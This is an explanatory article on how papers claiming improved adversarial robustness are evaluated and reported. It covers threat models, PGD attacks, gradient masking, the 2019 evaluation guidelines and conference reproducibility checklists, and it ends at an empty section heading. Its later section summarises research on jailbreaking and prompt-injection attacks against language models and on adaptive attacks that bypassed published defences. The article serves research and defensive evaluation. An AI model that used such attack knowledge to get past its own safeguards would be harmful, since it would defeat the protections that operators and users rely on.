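# Reporting checklists for claims of improved adversarial robustness

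## What is a claim of improved robustness, and why is it easy to get wrong?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Such a program may correctly label a photograph of a cat, then label it a dog after a change too faint for a person to notice. Researchers have published many training methods and other defences against this, usually with a table in which the new method beats the old ones. Many of those tables turned out to be wrong when other people tested the same models with stronger attacks.

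Two kinds of checklist are meant to catch such errors. Robustness researchers wrote the first kind, which gives advice on how to test a defence. Machine-learning conferences impose the second, a general reproducibility form that authors complete when they submit a paper. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Position* that robustness to small changes was still largely unsolved and that many evaluations lacked rigour.

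### What a claim has to specify

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, within stated limits, so that a model gets it wrong. These limits are part of a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes. The attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one, such as getting a malicious program classified as harmless. The attacker's knowledge ranges from the white-box case, in which they know the model's design and trained weights, to the black-box case, in which they can at most send inputs and observe outputs. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out that without a threat model, a robustness claim is often either impossible or trivial to refute.

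A perturbation budget, written ε, usually defines the permitted changes. It is the largest change to an input that the threat model allows, measured by a stated norm. The ℓ∞ norm ("L-infinity") measures the largest change to any single pixel value, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every pixel value by up to 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. This budget is common for CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers need not stay within such a budget, but they think testing against one is useful because a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

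Two numbers then describe a model. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on unaltered test inputs. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs it still classifies correctly after the attacks the researchers tried, and it is usually much lower. *Auto-ART* (2026) took ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, and their robust accuracy ranged from 43.21% to 70.69% at ε = 8/255. Improving robustness also lowers clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary models of the same architecture and found that the robust models were 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points less accurate on clean images. Readers can't see this loss if a paper reports only robust accuracy.

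### PGD and adversarial training

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It relies on the model's loss L, a number that is large when the model's answer is badly wrong. Training adjusts the model's weights θ to make the loss small. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to make the loss large. Given an image x with true label y, PGD starts from a point within the budget, usually a random one, and repeats the following step, in the notation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

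$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel value, the direction of change that increases the loss. The function sgn keeps only the direction, and each pixel value moves that way by the step size α. The projection Π then returns any value outside the allowed set 𝒮 to that set. For an ℓ∞ budget, a value is outside 𝒮 if it is more than ε from the original. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, four steps in the same direction move a pixel value from the original to the edge of the budget. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε.

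Adversarial training turns the attack into a defence: the model learns from adversarial examples that the training program generates against it as it goes along. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a minimum over a maximum. For N training images xᵢ with labels yᵢ and an ℓ∞ budget, it comes to this:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x_i+\delta, y_i)$$

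In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the permitted change δ that does the most harm. In the outer minimum, the trainer looks for weights that keep this harm small on average over the training images. Solving the inner problem exactly would give a guarantee against every permitted attack, but that is usually out of reach for large networks, so PGD approximates the maximum in both training and testing. A poor approximation can ruin the result. *Fast is better than free* (2020) describes models trained against FGSM that fell from reasonably robust to 0% accuracy against PGD within a couple of passes through the training data.

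### Why the measured figure is an upper bound

A model is robust on an image only if no permitted change fools it. A test covers only the changes that an attack happens to find. Write f for the classifier and a(xᵢ) for the change that the attack returns on the i-th of n test images, and let 1[·] equal 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\right] \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+a(x_i))=y_i\right]$$

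The true robust accuracy on a set of test images is at most the accuracy measured under an attack on those images. An image counts toward true robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under every change within the perturbation budget, and the attack's change is one of these. An attack can fail because no adversarial example exists within the budget or because the attack was too weak to find one, and the measured accuracy is the same in both cases.

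Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, contrast robustness evaluation with ordinary testing. The average loss on a held-out test set is an unbiased estimate of the true loss, but the loss under a particular attack is biased low, which makes the model look more robust than it is. They call the gap between the true and the measured adversarial loss the model's "obscurity" to that attack.

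A second source of error would remain even if PGD were a perfect optimiser. PGD raises the loss, but the claim is about the number of mistakes. The usual loss is an upper bound on the classification error, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that raising this bound does not guarantee any increase in the error.

A second attack can reverse a comparison between two models, as an invented example shows. Model B, trained with a new method, classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly. A ten-step PGD attack fools it on 30 of those 90, so its reported robust accuracy is 60%. An older model A classifies 84 clean images correctly and 52 under the same attack, which puts B ahead by 8 points. Another group then designs an attack based on B's inner workings. It fools B on 40 images, 25 of which the first attack had already fooled. An image counts as a failure if any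 attack succeeds on it, so the 15 new failures lower B's robust accuracy to 45%. Equal effort against A produces only two more failures, which leaves A at 50%.

A now leads by 5 points, although neither model has changed. The overestimation, meaning the reported robust accuracy minus the lowest accuracy later found under the same threat model, was 15 points for B and 2 for A. The 45% is only an upper bound on B's true robust accuracy, because a third attack within the budget could lower it further.

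### Three claims in one

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) makes a fairly typical claim. It reports that a plug-in component raises the "ensemble accuracy" of an adversarially trained ResNet-18, a small standard network, by 4.99% on CIFAR-10 compared with the same network without it. The paper also gives the budget, the step size and the attacks, including AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks used as a standard test.

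A statement of this kind, "method B is more robust than method A", contains three claims:

- the researchers attacked B strongly enough
- they tuned and attacked A as well as they did B
- the difference is larger than chance would produce.

Model B in the invented example failed at the first of these. Most of the robustness guidelines are about attack strength. They call for a precise threat model, sanity checks on the attacks, a full list of attack settings, and above all adaptive attacks, which are designed for the specific defence with full knowledge of how it works. Releasing code and checkpoints (the saved weights of a trained model) also helps, since outsiders can then attack the exact model in the paper.

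Unequal treatment of A is harder to spot, because the figure for B can be correct. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a model by plain PGD adversarial training and tracked its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. It peaked at 56.8% shortly after a scheduled cut in the learning rate and fell to 48.6% by the end of training. TRADES, a newer method that many considered a substantial advance, had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6% against the same attack, also from an early checkpoint. Comparing that figure with the older method's last checkpoint would have shown a gain of 8 points, due entirely to when training stopped.

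Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, then compared the basic settings in dozens of papers and found them highly inconsistent. A slightly different weight decay, which is a penalty on large weights, could by itself reduce robust accuracy by more than 7%. The test procedure also affects the reported figures. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tested on a quarter of the images, among other steps to reduce computation, and obtained figures about 0.5% above those on RobustBench. It tested the baselines the same way, so its own comparison is fair, but a reader who compared its figures with the leaderboard would credit the method with a gain that came from the test procedure.

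Several checklist items help make the comparison between an earlier defence and a new one fair. Carlini and colleagues ask authors to report the earlier defence's accuracy under the strongest attack on it. If it claimed 99% and later work cut that to 80%, the new defence has to beat 80%. They also ask for the worst result over all attacks on each image, which gives each defence a single score instead of letting the winner depend on the attack. Conference forms ask for training settings and hyperparameters, which readers need to judge how carefully the earlier defence was trained.

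Chance affects the results because training starts from random weights and shuffles the data, so two runs of the same method produce different models. Even within a single run, Rice and colleagues saw robust error vary by about 0.4 points over the last five passes through the data. The choice of test images adds more noise. At a robust accuracy near 50%, the standard error is half a point on 10,000 images and 5 points on 100. A lead of half a point from one run of each method is therefore weak evidence. The conference forms address this with items on error bars and the number of training runs with different seeds (the numbers that fix each run's randomness), but the 2019 robustness checklist has no item on repeating the training.

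### Gradient masking

The first of the three claims has failed most severely, often because of gradient masking, a defect in which a model's gradients mislead attacks even though adversarial examples still exist. PGD follows the gradient, so if the gradient is zero, random or wrong, PGD fails to find those examples and the model looks robust.

Thermometer encoding, a defence from 2018, shows how this happens. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that on a ten-level scale 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slightly brighter pixel usually gives the same row, which leaves PGD no gradient to follow. The defended network was trained against an attack designed for the encoded inputs, and its reported accuracy under that attack was 80% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, roughly 8/255. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) kept the encoding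 when running the network but replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. Accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47% in the same study, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust. In the original evaluation, adversarial examples made for another model had already cut accuracy to 67%, which was a warning sign because an attacker who knows less about a network should never do better than one who knows more.

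Masking can also arise by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in classifiers trained on voting data and traced them to the limits of floating-point arithmetic. The models often gave one answer with full confidence. One check for masking is to run a gradient-free attack and confirm that it does worse than PGD. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) applied this check to a range of classifiers and found masking in one type.

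Masking can still make a defence look far more robust than it is, as a recent case shows. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) studied a defence that looks at noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 61.8% under AutoAttack and 54.0% under PGD with 500 steps. Attacking a copy of the model that had a simpler combining rule, then using the resulting images on the original, reduced it to 32.6%. Averaging the gradient over the defence's randomness lowered it to 27.5%, and more steps with a different loss lowered it to 11.3%. The evaluation used only 100 test images, but sampling noise cannot explain a fall of fifty points.

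The first version of their own report contained a bug that allowed changes ten times larger than the budget, and they had to correct its results. An attack that exceeds the budget does not give a valid upper bound on robustness. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) argues more broadly that researchers often use flawed methods to test the attack algorithms themselves, so a robustness figure can be wrong because of faults in the attack used to measure it.

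### The re-evaluations of 2017 and 2018

Two studies made these scattered failures a recognised problem. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers and defeated all of them. Detectors are defences that try to flag adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. Six of the ten were significantly less effective than their designers had believed, even when the attacker did not know a detector was there. Against an attacker who did know, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

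The original evaluations overstated how well the detectors worked because they used weak attacks. One detector recognised 99% of adversarial examples from simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and raised false alarms on 28% of natural images. For seven of the ten detectors, they could not get the code, even on request, and had to rebuild the defence first. They recommended that researchers use strong attacks, show that attackers who know the defence also fail, report false alarms, test on more than MNIST (a set of handwritten digits), and release their source code. They conceded that many of these recommendations might seem obvious, but noted that most of the papers they had examined followed none of them.

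A year later, Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences at ICLR 2018, a leading conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that results from how the defence is built. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially, each under the threat model in its own paper. The two defences whose claims stood both used forms of adversarial training. Uesato and colleagues reached a similar result that year with gradient-free attacks, which reduced one image-denoising defence's accuracy under attack from 75% to 0% but barely changed the 47% achieved by adversarial training.

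Athalye and colleagues ended their paper with advice, including an example of a complete claim that states an accuracy, a norm, a value of ε, and what the attacker knows. In 2019, several of them worked with others to expand this advice into guidelines with a checklist. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported that the share of defences whose authors had tried an adaptive attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

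## What do the robustness evaluation guidelines ask for?

The guidelines grew out of a conference talk. The 2018 study of obfuscated gradients won a best-paper award at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. The award came with a second talk, which Carlini used to explain how to test a defence. Carlini (2018) then wrote up the advice in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*. Its main point is that a defence can beat every published attack and still fail against a new one. Carlini illustrates this with a toy cipher that shifts every letter by 13 places. The known attack shifts the letters back by 13. A cipher that shifts by 14 defeats this attack but is no more secure, because the attacker can shift back by 14.

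A notice on that page now directs readers to the longer 2019 guidelines by Carlini and eight colleagues at Google Brain, MIT and the University of Tübingen. They set out general principles and then a three-tier checklist of 25 main items, most with sub-items. For each item, they knew of several broken evaluations in which following the advice would have revealed the flaw.

### The three tiers

The top tier covers severe flaws, which can invalidate a robustness claim completely. It has nine items. The first is a warning not to follow the list mindlessly, and the other eight are these:

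| Severe flaws: item | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| State a precise threat model | Nobody can refute the claim, or anybody can |
| Run adaptive attacks on the complete defence | Existing attacks fail for reasons unrelated to robustness |
| Release code and pre-trained models | Errors survive because outsiders cannot test the defence |
| Report clean accuracy, and the effect of the rejection threshold if the defence can refuse to answer | The defence ruins ordinary performance |
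| Run basic sanity tests | A broken attack makes the defence look strong |
| Plot attack success against the perturbation budget until it reaches 100% | The attack fails even when it may change anything |
| Check that adaptive attacks beat all others, image by image | A cruder attack finds examples that the main attack missed |
| Describe all attacks and their settings | Readers cannot judge how strong the attacks were |

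Carlini and colleagues call the adaptive evaluation the most important section of any paper that develops a defence. Running existing attacks with default settings is not enough, because other researchers tuned those attacks against older defences.

The middle tier covers common pitfalls, which can hide a defence's failure. Many of these items apply only to certain kinds of defence.

| Common pitfalls: item | Failure it catches |
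|---|---|
| Use attacks that really differ from each other | The model has overfitted to the attack used in training |
| Try a gradient-free attack and a hard-label attack, which sees only the predicted class | Gradient masking |
| Transfer adversarial examples from a similar model | Gradient masking that another model's gradients get around |
| Average over the randomness of a randomised defence | Noisy gradients throw the attack off course |
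| Approximate components that have no useful gradient | The gradient never reaches the input |
| Check that the attack has converged | The attack stopped too early |
| Investigate the attack's settings, including random starting points | Poor settings weaken the attack, sometimes by orders of magnitude |
| Compare with earlier work, using the results of later attacks on it | The new defence beats a figure that others have already refuted |
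| Test rotations, noise and common corruptions if the claim is about robustness in general | The defence works against only one kind of change |

The seven special-case items apply to fewer papers. Authors should see whether they can prove a lower bound on robustness. They should also try at least 10,000 random changes per image, since a random search that succeeds where PGD failed means that PGD needs fixing. They should run both targeted and untargeted attacks, because aiming at each wrong class in turn sometimes works better than pushing the model away from the right one. If a defence has several parts, they should remove the protective ones and attack what is left. If the remaining model still looks robust, it probably contains something that breaks the attack. They should try any new attack on defences already known to be weak, because it is easy to design an attack that never works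 on anything. The remaining items are to say whether the defence is limited to images and to report the worst result over all attacks for each image. The last item also appears among the severe flaws, so the sorting is rough, as the guidelines' authors admit.

Several items cover randomness in the attack or in the defence at test time, but none covers training seeds, so a paper could follow the whole list and still report a single lucky training run. This omission was reasonable in 2019, when re-evaluations were lowering reported accuracies by tens of percentage points, because seeds usually change them by far less.

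### What belongs in a threat model

A threat model has to cover the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and it should fit the reason for the research. Carlini and colleagues list three reasons: stopping a real attacker, measuring worst-case behaviour, and comparing machines with people. Only a paper that appeals to security has to describe an attacker who might plausibly exist. Worst-case testing is useful even without such an attacker. If a system fails once in a billion inputs, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, whereas a deliberate search may find one quickly.

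The attacker's goal determines what counts as a successful attack. Forcing one particular wrong answer is harder in theory than forcing any wrong answer, so a test against the harder goal can't support a claim about the easier one. Papers also differ on whether an attack has to start from an image the model got right. In the earlier invented example, model A's robust accuracy would rise from 52% to 62% if only the images it first got right counted.

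The guidelines ask evaluators to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle, which cryptographers have used since the 19th century and which requires a system to stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. Carlini and colleagues apply it even to black-box threat models, where the attacker can't see the weights but may still know the method. They see no justification for studying a "zero-knowledge" attacker, who is unaware of the defence. Carlini and Wagner included such an attacker in their 2017 study of detectors, but only to show that some detectors failed even against an attacker like this. They later regretted not making this purpose explicit, and the 2019 guidelines discourage citing that study in support of the zero-knowledge setting.

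A defence may still keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Fresh random numbers for each input meet both conditions, provided that the attacker knows their distribution. A fixed random vector v added to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker who can compute the model's original output g(x) can subtract it from the observed output g(x) + v and recover v after one query.

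Capabilities are the changes that the attacker may make, usually to any altered input x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D measures the distance from the original x. This assumes that a change this small leaves the correct answer the same. Authors therefore need to choose D to suit the task. For inputs made of ones and zeros, the number of changed entries (the ℓ0 norm) may make more sense than the largest change. For malware the size of the change hardly matters, as long as the altered program still does its damage. Authors can also avoid fixing ε by reporting the average distance to the nearest adversarial example:

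$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\min_{x':\,f(x')\neq y} D(x,x')\right]$$

Here f(x′) is the model's answer and y is the correct one. A weak attack inflates this figure too, because it returns examples farther away than necessary.

The checklist also includes justifying the choice of norm and ε. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same flat grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. On CIFAR-10, noise of 0.2 makes most images unrecognisable. The usual budget of 8/255, about 0.03, is well below both limits, so it is not too large. But these limits don't justify choosing 8/255 over 6/255. The better reason for the exact value is that other papers use it, which makes results comparable.

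Anyone who attacks the defence later must also stay within the threat model. If a paper claims robustness to ℓ2 changes of at most 1.5, an attack with small ℓ∞ changes outside that limit may be informative, but it does not break the defence.

### A vague statement and a complete one

Suppose a paper introduces a new form of adversarial training for CIFAR-10 and describes its threat model like this:

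> Our method makes image classifiers significantly more robust to adversarial attacks. It outperforms earlier defences against strong white-box attacks such as PGD.

If another group runs PGD for 1,000 steps at ε = 8/255 and gets the accuracy down to 20%, the authors can answer that they had a smaller budget in mind, or another norm. Nothing they wrote contradicts this. Alternatively, a critic could paint every image grey and call the model broken, and nothing in the statement rules that out either. A complete statement for the same invented paper could read:

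> We claim robustness for one model, the ResNet-18 checkpoint we release, on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The attacker wants the model to give any wrong class. Images the model gets wrong without an attack also count as errors. The attacker knows the architecture, the weights, the training data, our code and the correct label of each image. The model uses no randomness at test time, and we keep nothing secret. The attacker may change each colour value of each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, by at most 8/255 (an ℓ∞ budget), and the new values must stay on that scale. The attacker cannot change the weights or the training data. We set no limit on attack steps, queries or computing time. We chose the 8/255 budget because people still recognise the images after such changes and because earlier papers use it. We make no claim about larger changes, other norms, rotations or blur. The lowest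 robust accuracy we found is 52.4%, counting an image as an error if any of our attacks succeeded on it. We claim that no attack within these limits lowers robust accuracy below 50%.

Anyone can refute this claim with a set of altered images on which the model scores 49%. Checking that the images stay within the budget takes one subtraction per colour value. The final sentence is needed because 52.4% is only an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy. A better attack could refute the promise of 50%, but "Our attacks left 52.4%" would still be true.

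### What changes for language models

Language models have no natural ε, which Rando and colleagues attribute to what counts as a failure. An image classifier's correct answer depends on the image, so replacing a cat with a dog is not an interesting attack, and a norm bound rules it out by keeping the attacked image close to the original. A jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards, has no original to stay close to, because the harmful reply is unacceptable whatever the prompt was. Some prompts still clearly shouldn't count as jailbreaks, such as one that contains the harmful text and asks the model to repeat it.

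Authors therefore have to spell out what ε would otherwise cover. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, drew up an early list with six entries:

- the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model)
- the part of the input that the attacker controls
- whether the attacker can also use images or sound
- the target, which may be an exact reply or any harmful one
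- how many tokens (short pieces of text) the attacker may change
- whether the attacker supplies ordinary text or alters the numerical vectors that represent it inside the model.

Small differences in the threat model can decide the result. Schwinn and colleagues got around one defence just by letting the attacker reword the harmful instruction, which the defence's threat model had held fixed. A usable statement of the threat model also needs the number of attempts and conversation turns, the rule for deciding whether a reply is harmful, and the exact version of the model, since companies update their models without notice. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who have the model's weights, those who see the probabilities of possible outputs, and those who see only the finished text.

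*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) states its threat model clearly. The attacker sends a single prompt, sees the reply, and has no access to weights, system prompts or safety filters. The benchmark explicitly excludes attacks that adapt over several turns. Readers therefore know what a score covers, but the score gives little evidence of how well a model withstands an attacker who tries again after a refusal.

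### Why a full set of ticks proves little

Carlini and colleagues warn in bold type that the items on their list are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They expect that some completely ineffective defences satisfy every item, while some of the strongest defences of the time, including the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, did not. They ask readers not to use the list directly to decide whether an evaluation is good enough, and they think following it blindly would probably do harm.

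This is somewhat hard to reconcile with the severe-flaws tier, where they write that an error on any item probably means the evaluation is beyond repair. A missing item is best read as a reason to look more closely. Authors who leave one out on purpose should explain why, and sometimes they will have a good reason.

Running every recommended test cannot show that no attack works, so the authors wanted other groups to keep re-evaluating published defences even if every paper ran them all. At the time, they counted about one re-evaluation paper for every ten that proposed new defences.

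### Revisions and later guidelines

"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" describes its checklist as a living document, and its authors expected the common flaws to change. They revised the text only lightly after the version of 18 February 2019. The additions call for running attacks from several random starting points and plotting the loss as well as the success rate, since the loss can still be rising after the success rate has levelled off. A new passage explains that a threat model shouldn't limit the attacker's computing power, because nobody can enforce a limit of, for example, 100 attack steps, and an attacker has little reason to stop there. A limit would be interesting only with a proof that attacks need an impractical amount of computation, such as at least 2³⁰ gradient evaluations. The revision left the three tiers unchanged and added nothing on training seeds.

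Later work on images examines the attacks more closely. In 2022, Pintor, Demetrio, Carlini and colleagues addressed how to debug failed attacks in *Indicators of Attack Failure*. *Evaluating the Evaluators* lists three common faults in tests of attack algorithms: mismatched models, unverified code and unequal computing budgets. The 2019 list covers part of this in its item on validating new attacks, but places that item among the special cases.

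Much of the newer advice for language models repeats the 2019 rule on adaptive attacks, because many authors had stopped following it. Nasr and colleagues bypassed twelve defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original tests. Those tests had often used fixed collections of old prompts or weak general-purpose attacks. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) asks for a "best-effort attempt" to adapt existing attacks to each new defence. (A prompt injection hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email.) *PIArena* (2026) adds that authors should test on several benchmarks, since defences that worked on one often failed on others.

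*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) specifies an attacker who knows the defence's policy. Its protocol also measures how much useful work the system still does and how often it asks the user for approval, the closest equivalents here to clean accuracy. The protocol states in advance what each possible result would mean. The 2019 checklist has no such item, but adding one would be useful because it would prevent authors from reinterpreting a bad result after seeing it.

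Not everyone follows the rule that the attacker knows the defence. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) uses an attacker who does not know which defence is in place and takes prompts from public circulation. It argues that adaptive robustness can't excuse a defence's failure against ready-made attacks. This argument is sound, and Carlini and Wagner used their uninformed attacker the same way in 2017. But while a weak attacker's success shows that the defence is bad, we learn almost nothing if the attack fails.

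One of the two newer recommendations with no real counterpart in the 2019 list is to have people attack the defence by hand. Algorithms find adversarial examples for image classifiers far better than people do, but Nasr and colleagues found that human testers succeeded against language models in every case they examined, including some where automated search failed. They advise authors to spend time trying to break their own defence and to make it easy for others to try.

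The other is to check how the evaluation decides that an attack has succeeded. A wrong class label is easy to detect, but researchers usually rely on another language model to judge whether text is harmful. According to Rando and colleagues, many such judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if it is harmless. Errors can also favour the defence. If its output filter resembles the judge, both will miss the same harmful replies, and the defence will get a nearly perfect score. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox, includes 13 judges from earlier work and warns users when their settings differ from the established ones. Standard judges make papers easier to compare but can still be wrong, so Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand.

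Researchers disagree most about how much computing power the attacker should have. Nasr and colleagues follow the 2019 guidelines in giving the attacker large resources, since a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours offers no real security. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, argue that real attackers have finite budgets and stop when an attack costs more than it brings in. They would report the number of arithmetic operations that an attack needs. In their tests on Qwen2.5, a family of open models, a gradient-based attack needed 20 times as much computation to reach a 50% success rate on the 7-billion-parameter model as on the 0.5-billion one. A low-compute attack based on ready-made prompt templates needed only 2.8 times as much.

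These compute measurements are useful for deciding how much protection a system needs. They are weaker as evidence of robustness because, like robust accuracy, they can only go down when a better attack is found. On the larger Qwen2.5 model, the template attack reached 50% with about a seventeenth of the gradient-based attack's computation, so a paper that had tried only the gradient-based attack would have greatly overstated the computation needed to break the model.

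The same study shows why the 2019 list requires the worst result over all attacks. After extra safety training on another model, Qwen3-4B, the gradient-based attack's success rate rose from 36% to 67%, while the success rate of an attack that uses a second language model to rewrite the prompts fell from 98% to 75%. Reporting only one of these results would have misrepresented the effect of the training. Ehghaghi and colleagues went beyond the 2019 list's requirements by running every attack with ten seeds and reporting confidence intervals. But each model was a single existing checkpoint, so the intervals do not include chance differences between training runs.

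## What do conference checklists ask for?

Conference checklists have covered chance differences between training runs from the start, though the 2019 robustness guidelines leave them out. The checklists were introduced because researchers across machine learning often could not reproduce published results. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre et al., 2020) lists several causes, including missing code, vague descriptions of the training procedure, misused statistics and selective reporting.

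Conference checklists define reproduction narrowly, as redoing an experiment with the same data and analytical tools. This definition excludes testing a published model with a stronger attack, because the attack is a new analytical tool. Someone who reruns a paper's weak attack and gets the same figure has reproduced the result, even if the model is easy to fool.

### How the NeurIPS checklist developed

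The first version came out of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in late 2018 and borrowed heavily from a form that the journal *Nature* uses for the life sciences. The organisers tested version 1.1 on authors preparing the final, "camera-ready" versions of their papers for the 2018 conference, due in January 2019. NeurIPS had already accepted these papers, so the answers could not affect its decisions. After the trial, the organisers clarified the wording and cut some redundant questions.

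According to Pineau and colleagues, NeurIPS required authors to fill in version 1.2 of its checklist, dated 27 March 2019, when they submitted in May and again with the camera-ready version in October. The checklist had 17 items, 11 of them about figures and tables with experimental results. Authors had to say whether they gave the range of hyperparameters they had considered, the method for choosing the best ones, the exact number of evaluation runs, error bars, and a mean with a measure of variation. They answered "yes", "no" or "not applicable" in the submission system and could add a comment. Under a separate policy, NeurIPS expected code from papers that tested a new algorithm, but only after acceptance, and did not enforce this.

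NeurIPS later replaced this form with a paper checklist that authors include in the same file as the paper. It now publishes the answers with each accepted paper, and every answer needs a justification of one or two sentences. The checklist also covers ethics, societal impact, licences, research on people and the use of language models. However, the 2026 version no longer has items on the exact number of runs or the range of hyperparameters tried, which matter for comparing training methods.

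The 2019 programme also included a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce accepted papers. In 2026, NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* made the challenge's successor an official conference track, open to studies that confirm or fail to confirm recent results. A re-evaluation of a recent defence could probably qualify, which would give some recognition to work that the 2019 robustness guidelines described as scarce.

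### The 2026 form

The NeurIPS form for 2026 has 16 questions. The first is whether the abstract and introduction match the results and state the important assumptions. No item requires a threat model, though a careful author might mention one under the first question, since it is an important assumption, or under the second, on limitations.

The item on experimental details covers training and test settings, including data splits, hyperparameters and how the authors chose them. For a robustness paper, the test settings should include the attack's perturbation budget, step size and number of steps. These details help readers, but a paper can satisfy the item by fully describing a weak attack.

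Authors can answer "Yes" to the question on statistical significance if they report error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests for at least the experiments that support their main claims. They should also state what varied, such as the data split or the model's initial weights. Suppose a group trains one model, attacks it five times from different random starting points, and reports the spread as an error bar. The group could honestly answer "Yes", but the error bar would not measure how much the results vary between training runs.

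Under compute, authors report the type of hardware, the memory, the time for each run and an estimated total. They should also disclose whether the whole project used more compute than the reported experiments, for example on failed attempts. A large unexplained total might be a sign that the authors tuned their own method much more than the baselines, but readers cannot confirm this because the form does not require a breakdown by method.

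The code and data question asks for the exact commands and software environment, with scripts for both the new method and the baselines. The NeurIPS handbook also says code submissions should include both training and evaluation code. In this field the evaluation code contains the attacks, so other researchers can check them for mistakes.

The NeurIPS checklist mentions model checkpoints under a general question on reproducibility. NeurIPS asks every paper to provide some reasonable way to reproduce its results, such as code, detailed instructions, access to a hosted model or a released checkpoint. If the main contribution is a new algorithm, as in most papers on robust training, a clear account of how to reproduce the algorithm is enough. Anyone who follows that account will train a new model with different weights, so they cannot attack the exact model that produced the published results.

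### What a "No" costs the author

NeurIPS rejects papers without review if the checklist is missing, but answering "No" with a proper justification is generally not a ground for rejection. One example of a justification NeurIPS gives is that error bars would take too much computation. Under the NeurIPS handbook, reviewers may not reject a paper simply because it comes without code, unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new benchmark.

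NeurIPS warns authors that reviewers will take a "No" badly on two questions, whether the claims match the results and whether the paper discloses enough to reproduce its main experiments. It promises to instruct reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations. Reviewers still use the checklist as one factor in their evaluation, so a "No" may count against a borderline paper.

"N/A" is more confusing. The general instructions define it as "not applicable" or "not available", but under the notes on the error-bar question it means that the paper has no experiments. An author who trained a single model and has no error bars should therefore answer "No", but could point to the general definition and answer "N/A". Readers then have to rely on the justification to find out whether the paper has no experiments or only lacks error bars.

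This makes the error-bar item rather weak for robust training. Adversarial training with a ten-step attack needs about 11 gradient computations per weight update, compared with one in ordinary training. Nearly every author in the field can therefore truthfully say that repeated runs take a lot of compute, and saying so meets the formal requirement.

### ICML, ICLR and AAAI

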